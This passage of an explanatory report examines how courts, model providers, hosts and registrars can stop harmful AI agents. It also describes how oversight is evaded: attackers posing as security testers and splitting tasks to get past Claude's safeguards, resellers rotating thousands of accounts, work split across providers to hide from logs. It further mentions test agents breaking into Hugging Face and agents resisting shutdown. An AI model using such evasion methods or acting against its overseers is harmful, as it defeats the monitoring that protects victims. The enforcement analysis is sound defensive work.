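# Governing AI Agents Where Courts and Regulators Have Weak Reach

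## Why courts and regulators struggle to reach AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as browsers, code and payment accounts. A chatbot asked about running shoes returns a list, while an agent can open a shop's website, compare prices, fill in the delivery address and pay. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) likens language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which carry out a task with little human involvement. OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser.

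When a shopping agent goes wrong, it usually buys the wrong size or pays too much. But a fraudster can use the same abilities, or they can fail in thousands of places at once, and then somebody has to stop the agent.

### One purchase and the companies behind it

Amazon sued over one such shopping agent, the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, so the public record shows how it works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the appeal ruling, describes the steps. A user with an Amazon account tells the Assistant what to buy. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the user's computer carries out on Amazon.com. Payment typically goes through a card the user has stored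 with Amazon, and therefore through a bank and a card network.

The user here is the operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and holds the accounts it uses. Perplexity acts as the model provider, a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program use another company's service, usually under an account and a contract). Amazon, the bank and the card network are intermediaries, companies whose services others need to act online. Hosting companies, which rent out servers, are also intermediaries, and they matter more for agents that do not run on a laptop.

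Perplexity can close the user's account, Amazon can try to block the agent, and the bank can decline the payment. These are forms of private enforcement, which means detecting and penalising conduct through contracts, technical blocks or exclusion, without a court or agency order.

### Four limits on legal reach

A lawsuit needs a defendant whom the plaintiff can name, bring before a court and, after winning, collect from. When an agent causes harm, the plaintiff may be unable to do any of these to its operator. Victims often see only network traffic. When OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). An agent that holds the keys to its own cryptocurrency wallet can pay for its own services, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) raises the question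 of who its operator then is. If no human directs the transactions, rules that target operators may apply to no one.

Operators in other countries are also hard to reach, because courts disagree on how far their orders extend. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that made Google remove search results worldwide, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in a later case. Damages also do little to deter an operator who has no money. Fraudsters exploited false names, borders and empty bank accounts long before agents existed, so these problems are mostly not new, but agents let one fraudster do much more.

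Courts are also slow compared with software. The standard example is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a dispute over a data analytics company, hiQ Labs, that scraped LinkedIn profiles, meaning it used software to copy their data automatically. hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022) dates the start of the dispute to 23 May 2017, when LinkedIn sent a letter demanding that hiQ stop. hiQ sued two weeks later. According to Neuburger (2022), in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*, a district court issued an injunction in 2017, an appeals court upheld it in 2019, the Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2021, and the appeals court ruled again in 2022. The final judgment came on 8 December 2022, more than five and a half years after the letter. It barred hiQ, which was by then defunct, from scraping LinkedIn, required it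 to delete its code and data, and awarded LinkedIn $500,000.

In 2017, hiQ persuaded a judge to issue an injunction forbidding LinkedIn's technical block, and the appeals court twice agreed. The case shows that courts can be slow and that they can also restrain a private company trying to enforce its own terms.

hiQ is an extreme case, since the law was unsettled and both sides could afford to go on. Courts can issue emergency orders, and they did so in 2010 and 2011 against two botnets, networks of hijacked computers. Perez points out that even then investigators must first find the infrastructure to seize, and the harm continues while they look. Amazon's suit against Perplexity moved faster than hiQ's and still changed nothing for the agent. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon sued in November 2025, and the appeals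 court paused the resulting ban before it took effect in March. The court threw the ban out on 4 August 2026 and, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, left that ruling in place in September.

Regulators can act much faster when they can give orders to a large, known company. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from it and from a sister model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez describes. That speed depended on Anthropic being a domestic firm that controlled its own servers. Regulators have no such firm to order when an agent's operator is anonymous and abroad.

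A third limit is that an agent is not a legal person. Nobody can sue it, and punishing it would achieve little. Kolt considers the usual ways to enforce duties on someone who acts for others: ending the relationship, legal penalties, and informal sanctions such as damage to reputation. AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison term would deter them. An agent built to care about its own funds would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one built to care about its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Switching an agent off remains possible in principle, but Kolt notes that this may be disruptive where much depends on the agent, or difficult if it resists. Corporations raise a similar problem, but they have assets to seize and managers to hold responsible.

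Courts therefore have to find a person behind the agent, and that person may not be one the plaintiff wants to sue. In the Amazon case, the appeals court read the US anti-hacking statute as covering access by a person, not by a software tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the court held that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the agent's help. That leaves individual shoppers, whom Amazon presumably has little wish to sue. The ruling is narrow. The court assessed Amazon's chances on an early record and left contract claims open. Cooley stresses that the result could be different if an agent had more autonomy or its maker's servers contacted the website directly.

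Control over an agent is also divided. Amazon can shut the Assistant out of Amazon but cannot control what it does at other shops. Perplexity can close an account, but the user can then take the same task to a competitor. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, identifies fragmented accountability as a structural pattern unlikely to resolve on its own. The problem grows when agents interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures that spread through shared infrastructure and that no single operator can stop. It also describes harms that emerge from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor to pursue.

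*Operational Agency* (2026) considers platforms where thousands of agents interact and pick up strategies from each other, so that a harmful act may not trace back to any one person's choices. As a partial answer, it suggests that a court could apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care to the platform operator's decision to let agents interact without moderation. This would give a plaintiff someone to sue, but it would not by itself let anyone stop the agents while the harm is happening.

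### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, has tried to count how often harmful AI systems get stopped and who stops them. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code each incident independently under fixed instructions, and settled their disagreements by a procedure he had set before applying it to the whole collection. He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

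Each incident received one of six outcome codes.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all 1,213 | Share of the 241 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% | – |
| A developer or other private organisation, for example by withdrawing a product | 76 | 6.3% | 31.5% |
| An agency or executive order | 58 | 4.8% | 24.1% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| An infrastructure company, such as a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% | 14.1% |
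| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 2.6% | 13.3% |

Private organisations and infrastructure companies together account for 110 stops, while courts and agencies account for 99. Given the four limits above, one might expect a much wider margin. Infrastructure companies, the group closest to the intermediaries in the shopping example, stopped fewer than 3% of the recorded incidents. The figures therefore support the view that courts rarely stop harmful AI, but they give no reason to assume that private companies stop what courts don't.

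The 80% no-stop share depends partly on definitions. Perez counts a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so a company that pulls a product after a completed accident counts as no stop. The database also holds only publicly reported incidents, so it probably misses many successful stops, such as a bank quietly freezing a rogue agent's account. Nobody knows what share of all incidents it captures. The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of cases, and when Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were hard, he changed five. Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the no-stop share to about 86%.

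There is little evidence about AI agents in particular. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved systems that acted over several steps with limited supervision, and Perez's definition of such systems includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. About 32% of those 120 incidents were stopped, compared with 18% of incidents involving systems with no such autonomy.

Perez also asked what was missing when a stop was possible in principle but absent. It was legal authority in 506 of the 632 cases across the whole collection, but technology in 30 of the 35 cases involving autonomous systems. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots. The result depends on how one classifies deepfakes and similar content, which Perez's rules treat as a legal gap. Still, it is a reason not to assume that better law alone would bring agents under control.

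### The law behind private enforcement

A company can close an account without a judge's permission, so private enforcement often works as an immediate alternative to law. But the company's freedom to act, and often its reason for acting, comes from background law. LinkedIn eventually won because the court held its user agreement enforceable, so its power to exclude rested on contract.

As Perez puts it, having a technical barrier does not establish a legal right to use it. Barriers can also fail, as eBay's did when a competitor kept collecting its web pages with an automated program called a crawler. A court ordered the competitor to keep the crawler off eBay's site. California's highest court later refused Intel a similar order against unwanted emails, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how the computers worked.

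Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, expects private firms to build most of the controls on agents, because customers will pay for agents they can direct and websites want to keep malicious ones out. He sees weaker incentives to address risks that affect everyone at once, such as a single instruction planted on a supplier's website that hijacks many businesses' agents. Governments still have a role where firms build the controls. Only governments can open their systems for checking official identity documents, and regulation made fraudulent card charges easier to dispute.

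The threat of regulation can be enough to change what a company does. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed a model release under protest because the US government asked it to, although no binding order required the delay. Whether a measure is "non-state" is therefore a matter of degree. A shop that blocks a bot for its own reasons is near the non-state end, Anthropic's withdrawal under a government directive is at the other end, and OpenAI's delay is in between.

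### When a chokepoint works

A chokepoint is an intermediary, or a small group of them, that harmful activity depends on and cannot cheaply replace. It works as a point of control under three conditions: the activity concentrates there, the intermediary can detect and exclude it, and moving elsewhere is costly. The last condition can be put as a sum:

damage to the offender = replacement cost + income lost while replacing

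Replacement cost is the money and time needed to replace the service that was cut off. The enforcer has to weigh the damage against its own costs, including staff time and any innocent customers it loses by mistake.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraudster's agent earns $400 a day from a fake shop. If an enforcer takes away the shop's web address, the fraudster spends $10 on a new one and loses three hours of earnings, about $60 in total. If the enforcer takes away its payment account, the fraudster spends $1,000 on a replacement and loses ten days of earnings, or $5,000 in total. If each measure costs the enforcer $200, the first barely disrupts the business, while the second may end it. When being cut off by one service costs the fraudster little, the harmful activity moves to another, which is called displacement.

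The concentration of cybercrime at a few companies does little on its own to prove that intervening there would work. *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) reviews a decade of research that found such concentration and proposed such interventions, and it suggests four checks.

The concentration has to be real. One widely used public list of phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) included about 40% of all phishing addresses but every one that imitated PayPal, so anyone relying on it would overestimate how much criminals targeted PayPal. The concentration must also have a structural cause, such as criminals' difficulty in getting paid, which is why studies of spam pointed to the few banks that took its payments. If criminals use a company only because it is cheap, driving them out may scatter them and make them harder to watch.

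The next check is how offenders will respond. After the drug market Silk Road was taken down, copycats replaced it and the trade became more robust. The last check is whether the enforcer is able and willing to act. A company that is not harmed by the abuse has little reason to spend money on stopping it, and police forces that promote officers by number of arrests may prefer many small cases to one case against an important intermediary.

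The calculation assumes an offender who wants to make money and will pay to carry on. That assumption fits fraud, but it fits poorly when an honest operator's agent malfunctions. The operator will usually welcome the interruption, so what matters is how fast someone notices the problem. Agents may also change the calculation. If an agent can find a new host or open a new account without its operator's help, replacing a lost service takes less time and labour, and a service that was hard for a human offender to replace may no longer be hard to replace.

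## Model providers: usage terms, monitoring and account bans

An agent whose model is hosted on a provider's servers has to call those servers repeatedly while it runs, and every call goes through an account. The provider can therefore stop the agent by refusing its calls, even if the operator is abroad and unidentified. This works only if the provider notices the harm and the operator has no good substitute for the account or the model.

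### From sign-up to ban

Model providers' control starts when a customer opens an account. According to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), people in China who want American models face blocks on connections from the country, phone verification, credit card requirements and know-your-customer identity checks that use live biometric data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and that the company has since tightened verification for all three. Customers can also reach Anthropic's Claude models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which puts another company between the provider and the user.

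The customer also accepts usage terms, which give the provider contractual grounds to ban the account. Some terms restrict who can be a customer. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and that OpenAI also bars the use of ChatGPT in China. Others restrict what the customer does, and these are harder to apply because the provider has to judge the customer's purpose. A request to look for weaknesses in a company's network may come from its own security staff or from someone planning to break in.

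Automated systems screen requests while the customer is using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how smaller AI systems called classifiers do this for Claude Fable 5. They check the user's requests and the model's output, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, so a user who slightly evades the classifiers usually gets only material from within that margin, not harmful material. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and a weaker model answers instead.

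A provider has reason not to ban users over a single automated flag, because most flags can be false when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million users each send one security-related request and that 100 of those requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the provider banned everyone flagged, it would lose about a hundred harmless customers for each harmful one.

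Providers therefore also look for patterns across many requests and accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts point to an organised campaign. Human investigators then try to identify who is behind it by comparing network addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests. Sometimes other companies have seen the same people on their services. To make such reviews possible, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this condition puts it at a disadvantage with customers.

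If the investigation confirms a problem, the provider can warn the operator, or slow, suspend or close the account. A warning may be enough for a business whose agent is stuck sending the same message, since the business also wants it to stop. Warning a deliberate attacker mostly gives them time to prepare another account.

A ban doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Any passwords it stole are still compromised, and software it installed on a victim's computer can keep running without the model. The provider may be able to identify the victims from the model calls, so notifying them can matter as much as the ban. The provider can also pass technical details to other providers, who may have the same customer.

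### What the provider can see

According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a model provider typically logs the input, output, time, session and account for each model call. The provider does not see the agent's actions elsewhere, the tools the agent uses, the computer it runs on, or any software that rewrites material before it reaches the model.

In one of their examples, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that making customers feel guilty works, and escalates to harassment. The provider would have the drafts in its logs, but it would not know how many messages were sent or how people reacted unless the agent fed that information back to the model. Another of their agents monitors prices and overwhelms a shop's servers with requests. If the requests come from a loop in ordinary code, the model may have written that loop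 once and had no further part in it. In that case, the provider would see only a few harmless-looking lines of code.

Agents often send the result of each step back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. A provider may therefore see much of what an agent is doing. But an operator who wants to hide can control what gets sent and can also divide the work between providers. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Each company's logs could contain only the part of the attack that used its own product.

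In a 2026 analysis of malicious users, Anthropic found that the techniques users asked about were the best sign of how dangerous those users were. It expects this sign to weaken as more attackers ask about the same techniques and differ instead in the software they build around the model to chain its answers together. That software runs where the provider cannot see it.

The victim, by contrast, has a record of the harmful traffic but not of the account behind it. Connecting the two requires searching the provider's logs, which can be slow even when the provider is also the operator. According to Perez, OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own test agents.

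### Cases that Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one case from detection to ban. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, such as scanning networks, exploiting weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting the data it took. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

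The group got past Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. It also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained, peaking at several operations per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

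Anthropic's ten-day investigation was very fast compared with the five and a half years of *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, but slow compared with the agent, which needed two to six hours to get into a database, copy it and sort the contents, with 5 to 20 minutes of human attention. The ten days exclude the time before detection, which is unknown because Anthropic gives no date for the first attack. Anthropic also saw evidence that the group had passed some of its access on to other teams, which closing the accounts could not reverse. Separately from any enforcement, Claude slowed the attackers by sometimes inventing results, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check what it reported.

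The other published cases concern distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on another's answers. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that companies often do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model. Anthropic objects to competitors using fake accounts to distil Claude. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories of doing so, and Google and OpenAI also complained about Chinese companies that month. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers, summarised by Uren. These campaigns are the best evidence of how a large organisation gets and keeps access that a provider wants to deny it, although the harm is different from that of a break-in.

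| Campaign, as Anthropic attributes it | Target | Scale | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 organisations | A handful of confirmed break-ins | Detected mid-September 2025, start unknown | Bans over ten days, notices to victims and authorities |
| DeepSeek | Claude's reasoning, and ways to rephrase politically sensitive questions | Over 150,000 exchanges | Not published | Accounts traced to specific researchers |
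| Moonshot | Reasoning, coding, tool and computer use | Over 3.4 million exchanges, hundreds of accounts | Not published | Accounts matched to senior staff |
| MiniMax | Coding and tool use | Over 13 million exchanges | Detected while still running | Anthropic watched it switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours |
| Alibaba | Claude's capabilities | 28.8 million exchanges, over 25,000 accounts | Ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Letter to US lawmakers |

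After the three February cases, Anthropic shared technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. None of the five cases includes the time between the first misuse and its detection, which is probably the most useful number for judging whether account bans are fast enough for agents.

### Why the reports cannot show what providers miss

These are only the cases that Anthropic caught. If a provider reports banning 100 malicious operators, there may have been 110 or 10,000 in total, and the report would look the same. A rise in reported cases is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from more misuse or better detection.

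Providers probably also miss different kinds of misuse from those they catch. The espionage group's activity was conspicuous, and Anthropic caught it because the group persisted. A patient operator with one target and a plausible story would leave much less of a pattern. Anthropic suggests that the case likely reflects how attackers use other leading models too. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, so it cannot confirm the claim from its own logs.

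Estimating the share of attacks a provider misses requires a source of cases that does not depend on the provider's own detection. As a hypothetical example, suppose investigators used victims' records to identify 50 break-ins by agents running on one company's model. If the company had already banned the operators in 10 of those cases, its detection rate would be around 20%. Such cases would be very hard to compile today, because victims usually cannot tell which company's model an attacker used. Outside testers could instead run simulated campaigns through ordinary accounts and record how many the provider noticed, and how quickly. Real attackers may use different methods from the testers, but the results would still be more informative than a list of the attacks the provider caught.

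### Fewer safeguards for vetted users

A provider often cannot tell an attacker's request from a defender's, but it can decide what to allow based on who is asking. Anthropic does this by selling the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted, and Anthropic released it, in collaboration with the US government, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic charged the same price for both at launch.

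Access had widened somewhat by late 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply through verification programmes, and the current Fable and Mythos still share one underlying model. The restrictions seem to affect ordinary users little outside the sensitive fields. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards stepped in. Users working on security are affected more, because the safety margin blocks many legitimate requests. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained.

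With two tiers of access, much depends on the vetting. Someone who takes over an approved organisation's account, or an employee who abuses it, gets the model with fewer safeguards. Monitoring is supposed to catch this, and Mythos models come with 30-day data retention by default. But Anthropic lets some approved security customers keep existing zero-data-retention agreements until a system that runs the monitoring on their own servers is ready. Anthropic therefore has less data from those customers to review if something goes wrong.

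### The June 2026 export directive

On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic under export control rules to cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. It covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it switched off both models for everyone late that evening, as Kahn (2026) reported.

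The government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis, according to Perez. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, including competitors' products that outsiders can test. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also raises more false alarms in routine coding. The government allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

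The episode shows how quickly a provider can stop a hosted model. One company ended all use of two models within hours, including use by agents in the middle of a task. But it could not block users by nationality, because the phone number, card details and network address that a provider may hold do not establish citizenship. A French engineer who lives in Texas can have an American phone, card and address. The company shut off even Mythos 5, which only a small number of vetted organisations had, presumably because approving an organisation does not reveal the nationality of each employee who uses its account.

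Access returned because the government withdrew its demand, and Anthropic did not announce any new way to check nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. These would be a large undertaking for a consumer product, because the provider would have to collect and verify an identity document from every user, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model. Even then, the provider would know only who had opened each account, which may since have been resold to someone else.

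### New accounts and resold access

The simplest response to a ban is to use another account, and organised groups keep many in reserve. The three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. They got access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. The reseller also mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the campaign harder to detect.

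Spreading the work this way makes each account look ordinary. In the Alibaba campaign, more than 25,000 accounts made 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, an average of at most about 26 per account per day. A busy programmer could easily reach that. Usage probably varied widely between accounts, but the average shows why a limit on each account would not have stopped the campaign. A provider does better if it can link the accounts and close them together. Shared payment methods and synchronised request patterns helped to expose DeepSeek's accounts.

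Resellers also operate openly. In one office building in Beijing's Haidian district, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Feldman describes resellers who advertise on public sites, take payment in yuan and forward each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad. Most of the demand seems unrelated to attacks, and Uren lists professors, students, developers and hobbyists among the buyers.

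Resale undermines identity checks, and stricter checks do not easily fix this. Uren reports that suppliers use forged documents and, where those fail, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people to pass the verification in person. The provider then has on file the name of a real person who has never used the model. Even if the reseller passed the check honestly, the provider would identify only the reseller, not the operator whose agent sends the requests. Banning the reseller's account cuts off the harmless customers along with the harmful one, and all of them can go to another reseller.

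Resold access is also cheap. Uren reports that Chinese users pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official rate. Resellers can afford this partly because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk and share one subscription among several customers. Some also charge for a leading model but send the requests to a cheaper one. And some sell their customers' requests and the model's answers to Chinese AI developers, who use them for distillation. This may not matter much to a student, but someone planning a break-in would be giving a record of the plan to a stranger who might sell it. That risk, and the chance of getting a worse model than the one advertised, probably deter a serious attacker more than the cost of a replacement account does.

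### Open-weight models

An operator can avoid providers' accounts by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. As long as the operator also controls the machine, no company sees the requests or can refuse them. Many people use open-weight models through hosting services, which have their own accounts and logs and can ban customers much as Anthropic can. An operator who rents a bare server and installs the model there still deals with a hosting company, but not with a model provider.

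In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, warned of a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, which directs a model through the steps of an attack. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of such software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is good evidence that attackers are using both open models and illegal resellers, either of which can get them round a ban. The NCSC did not say how many attacks used each, or how many of the attackers had been banned anywhere. Some may have chosen an open model because it was cheap.

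How much capability an operator loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far such models trail the best hosted ones, and overall they are still some months behind. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that they had caught up, so restricting the leading models would no longer keep hacking abilities from attackers. Anthropic's tests that month partly support this. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 and reproduced its demonstration. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and by then old model, could also produce the demonstration, so the test was too easy to show that Kimi matched Fable on hard problems.

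The best hosted models have also kept improving. On a test of realistic attack scenarios, Anthropic reports scores of 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. An open-weight model that matched Mythos 5.1 would still have scored well below Mythos 5.2.

Resale may help narrow the gap between open-weight and closed models. If resellers sell their logs to developers who train open-weight models on them, each customer who evades a ban helps a little to improve models that no provider can ban people from using. Anthropic warns of this danger and uses it to argue for stricter export controls, which would also protect its business. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of open-weight models' capability comes from distillation rather than their developers' own work.

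### When a ban hurts

For a model, the earlier sum for the damage from being cut off needs another term, because the replacement may be worse:

damage to the offender = replacement cost + income lost while replacing + income lost because the replacement is worse

Suppose again that a fraudster's agent earns $400 a day (all figures here are invented). If the provider closes one account and the fraudster has twenty more, the fraudster loses almost nothing. If the provider finds and closes all of them and the fraudster needs a day to set up an open-weight model, the fraudster loses $400 in income. If the open-weight model is also less convincing and earns only $300 a day, the fraudster loses another $100 every day, or $9,000 over three months. Most of the loss then comes from the difference in quality, and that part disappears once an open-weight model can do the job equally well.

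That point may already have come for many crimes. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An attacker looking for such weaknesses does not need the best model available. A ban should be a bigger obstacle to someone attacking a well-defended target, where success may depend on finding a flaw that others have missed.

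A ban deprives an operator of a particular ability only until open-weight models catch up. Suppose hosted models become able to carry out a certain kind of attack in January and open-weight models follow in July. An operator banned in February loses the ability for five months, and one banned in June loses it for one. Restricting a new model to vetted users from the first day can keep the ability from attackers for much longer than banning them after months of use, and defenders can use that time to repair the flaws the model finds.

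Operators who follow the rules usually have the most to lose from an account ban. A business that has built its product on one provider's API, under its real name and with no spare accounts, may have to stop trading while it appeals. It therefore has a strong reason to respond to a warning, which is why account controls work well on careless operators whose agents malfunction. This dependence on one account also makes a mistaken ban expensive for the business.

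A provider can no longer monitor a determined attacker who switches to a model on their own machine. In the espionage case, Anthropic was able to warn the organisations under attack because it had logs. If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider would have had logs, and the targets would have had to discover the break-ins themselves.

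## Hosting companies and domain registrars

An operator who runs an open-weight model does not need a model provider, but the agent still needs a computer, an internet connection and sometimes a web address. Other companies usually supply these. These companies see less of the agent's work than a model provider does, because they handle its traffic and not its instructions, but they can cut it off whichever model it uses.

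### Who can switch off what

A hosting company, or host, can shut down a customer's server or disconnect it, which stops any agent running there. A network provider carries traffic between the host and the rest of the internet. It can block single addresses or disconnect the host, which also cuts off the host's other customers.

A domain registrar sells web addresses such as example.com, and a registry keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com or .cn. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* that a registrar can put a name into a state called clientHold, which takes it off the published list. The server keeps running, but people can no longer reach it through that name. Registrars matter mainly when an agent runs something the public visits, such as a fake shop, because an agent that only visits other people's websites doesn't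 need a domain name.

### From complaint to suspension

Suppose an agent on a rented server is flooding a shop's website with requests. The shop's logs show the network address the requests come from, and a public register shows which host holds that address and where to send complaints. The shop sends the host the address, the times and some sample requests. The times matter because the host may have given the same address to a different customer the day before.

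The host then matches the complaint to an account. It may forward the complaint and give the customer a deadline, which is usually enough for an honest operator. If the harm is serious, it may suspend the server at once. It doesn't need to know whether the software is an AI agent, because the flood of requests breaks its terms either way.

Some hosts, known as bulletproof hosts, ignore or resist complaints and charge their customers extra for this, so complaining to them is pointless. The shop can still complain to the network provider that connects the host to the internet, or to the registrar if the operator also runs a website.

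### McColo and the return of spam

The best-known case of a host being taken offline by its network providers is McColo, a Californian hosting company. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that its customers included fake pharmacies and the controllers of several large botnets, and that complaints about them achieved nothing. The Washington Post then showed the results of an investigation to McColo's two network providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both chose to drop McColo without a court order, and it went offline on 11 November 2008.

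Six major botnets lost contact with the people controlling them, and spam fell immediately around the world. Clayton confirmed the drop in seven weeks of email sent to a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, measured a fall of about 60% in attempts to deliver spam and saw others report falls of anywhere from 5% to 90%. It thought the low figures probably came from people who counted only the spam that had got past their blocklists. Clayton's data fit that explanation. Mail to non-existent addresses, which the provider rejected before its main filter, fell from as many as 900,000 messages a day to about 50,000.

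But the hijacked computers were still infected and needed only a new controller. They began sending spam again when the network provider Telia reconnected McColo for a few hours. Mega-D, one of the botnets, was back within weeks. It soon accounted for up to 48% of the spam that one security firm caught in its traps, according to eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback*. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reported from Google's data that total spam began to rise after two weeks and took four months to recover fully.

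Two companies' decisions to drop a customer led to four months of much less spam, which is a good result for such a small action. The benefit may have lasted a little longer than four months. Google estimated that spam had grown by about 1% a day in 2008 (Dark Reading, *Spam Is Making A Comeback, Google Finds*), so when spam returned to its old level, it was probably still below where it would otherwise have been.

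Later disconnections achieved much less. Google's figures, reposted in MxToolbox's *Spam and Virus Trends from Google Postini* (2010), show that spam recovered in less than a month after a host called 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after another, Real Host, went offline. Botnet operators had probably learned from McColo not to keep all their controllers in one place. The Federal Trade Commission had obtained a court order to take 3FN offline, whereas McColo's network providers acted on their own. The order gave the disconnection a firmer legal basis but did not make its effect last longer.

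### Suspending domain names

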